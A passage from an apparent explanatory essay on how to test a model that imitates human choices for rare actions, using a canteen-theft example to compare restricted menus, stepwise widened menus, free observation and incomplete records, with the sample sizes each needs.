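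Extrapolating the distance is better than extrapolating the error itself, but the distance may also grow as S becomes rarer. A tester could check for this with sets that get 10%, 1% and 0.1% of free choices. The 0.1% set would need about 400,000 observations to yield 400 usable ones, and the tester would still have to extrapolate by another factor of 100 to reach actions that people take once in 100,000 occasions.

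Natural restrictions can help separate the causes of the error. When a canteen runs out of curry, a strike stops the buses, or a website loses a payment method, people choose from a smaller menu without an experimenter suggesting what to pick. Comparing their choices with volunteers' choices from the same menu shows how much the experiment itself changes behavior. However, natural restrictions still displace people who would have chosen the missing option, and they rarely leave only unusual or harmful actions.

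### Widening the menu step by step

A tester can use nested menus to see how the result changes as ordinary options return. Suppose each canteen customer obeys Luce's axiom, and the two groups of thieves are the same as before. The tester first offers the two methods of theft with a few unpopular dishes, then adds more popular ones. The table shows what the tester would find.

| Ordinary options offered, by their share of normal choices | Share of choices that are thefts | Walkouts as a share of thefts | Choices needed to see 1,000 thefts |
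|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 18% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 49% | 53,000 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 77% | 166,000 |
| All | 0.01% | 83% | 9.1 million |

As ordinary dishes return to the menu, honest customers go back to them, so habitual thieves make up a larger share of those who steal. With only 1% of normal choices restored, the restriction error falls from 0.72 to 0.06, and the tester needs about 1/55 as many choices as under free behavior. The steep rise in the third column is also a sign that the volunteers' original 11% was wrong.

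It is hard to know when to stop widening the menu. A tester who reached 77% could not tell whether the figure would end at 83% or move much further, because a tiny group of even more habitual thieves might emerge only on the full menu. A figure that barely changed from menu to menu would be encouraging but would not rule out a late shift. Wider menus also don't fix errors caused by the experiment itself, such as volunteers assuming that theft is allowed because it is on the list.

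### Waiting for free behavior

The only way to avoid the restriction error altogether is to observe people who are free to do anything. Measuring the split between rare actions this way takes the huge numbers of observations described earlier. Checking that an imitator doesn't do something much too often takes far fewer, because the absence of an action is also evidence. If people did something once in 1,000 occasions, there would be only a 5% chance of never seeing it in 3,000 observations. So if an imitator gives an action that probability and it never appears in 3,000 free observations, the tester can reject the imitator at the usual 95% level. The same observations can be used to check many actions, and about 9,900 are enough to check 1,000 sets of actions at that probability with a 5% chance of even one false alarm.

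Smaller errors require more observations. Showing that people do something less than once in 100,000 occasions takes about 300,000 observations in which nobody does it. The observations also have to come from the situations in which the imitator will act, since a quiet month in one canteen is weak evidence of how people behave in a crowded canteen elsewhere.

A tester can also save time by watching only the visits where the action is most likely. If 80% of thefts happen in 1% of visits, say during the lunchtime rush on busy days, watching only those visits yields 80 times as many thefts per hour. The tester might use the imitator to pick the visits, but an imitator that is wrong about when people steal would pick the wrong ones. Watching a small random sample of the other visits would guard against large mistakes.

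Existing records of rare behavior are even cheaper, but they contain only the cases somebody noticed. If the canteen's staff catch 40% of walkouts and 10% of people who hide food, walkouts make up 95% of recorded thefts instead of 83%. That error of 0.12 is much smaller than the error of 0.72 from the volunteers, and the tester can correct it if the detection rates are known. Estimating those rates takes a separate study, such as a week with extra observers at the tills.
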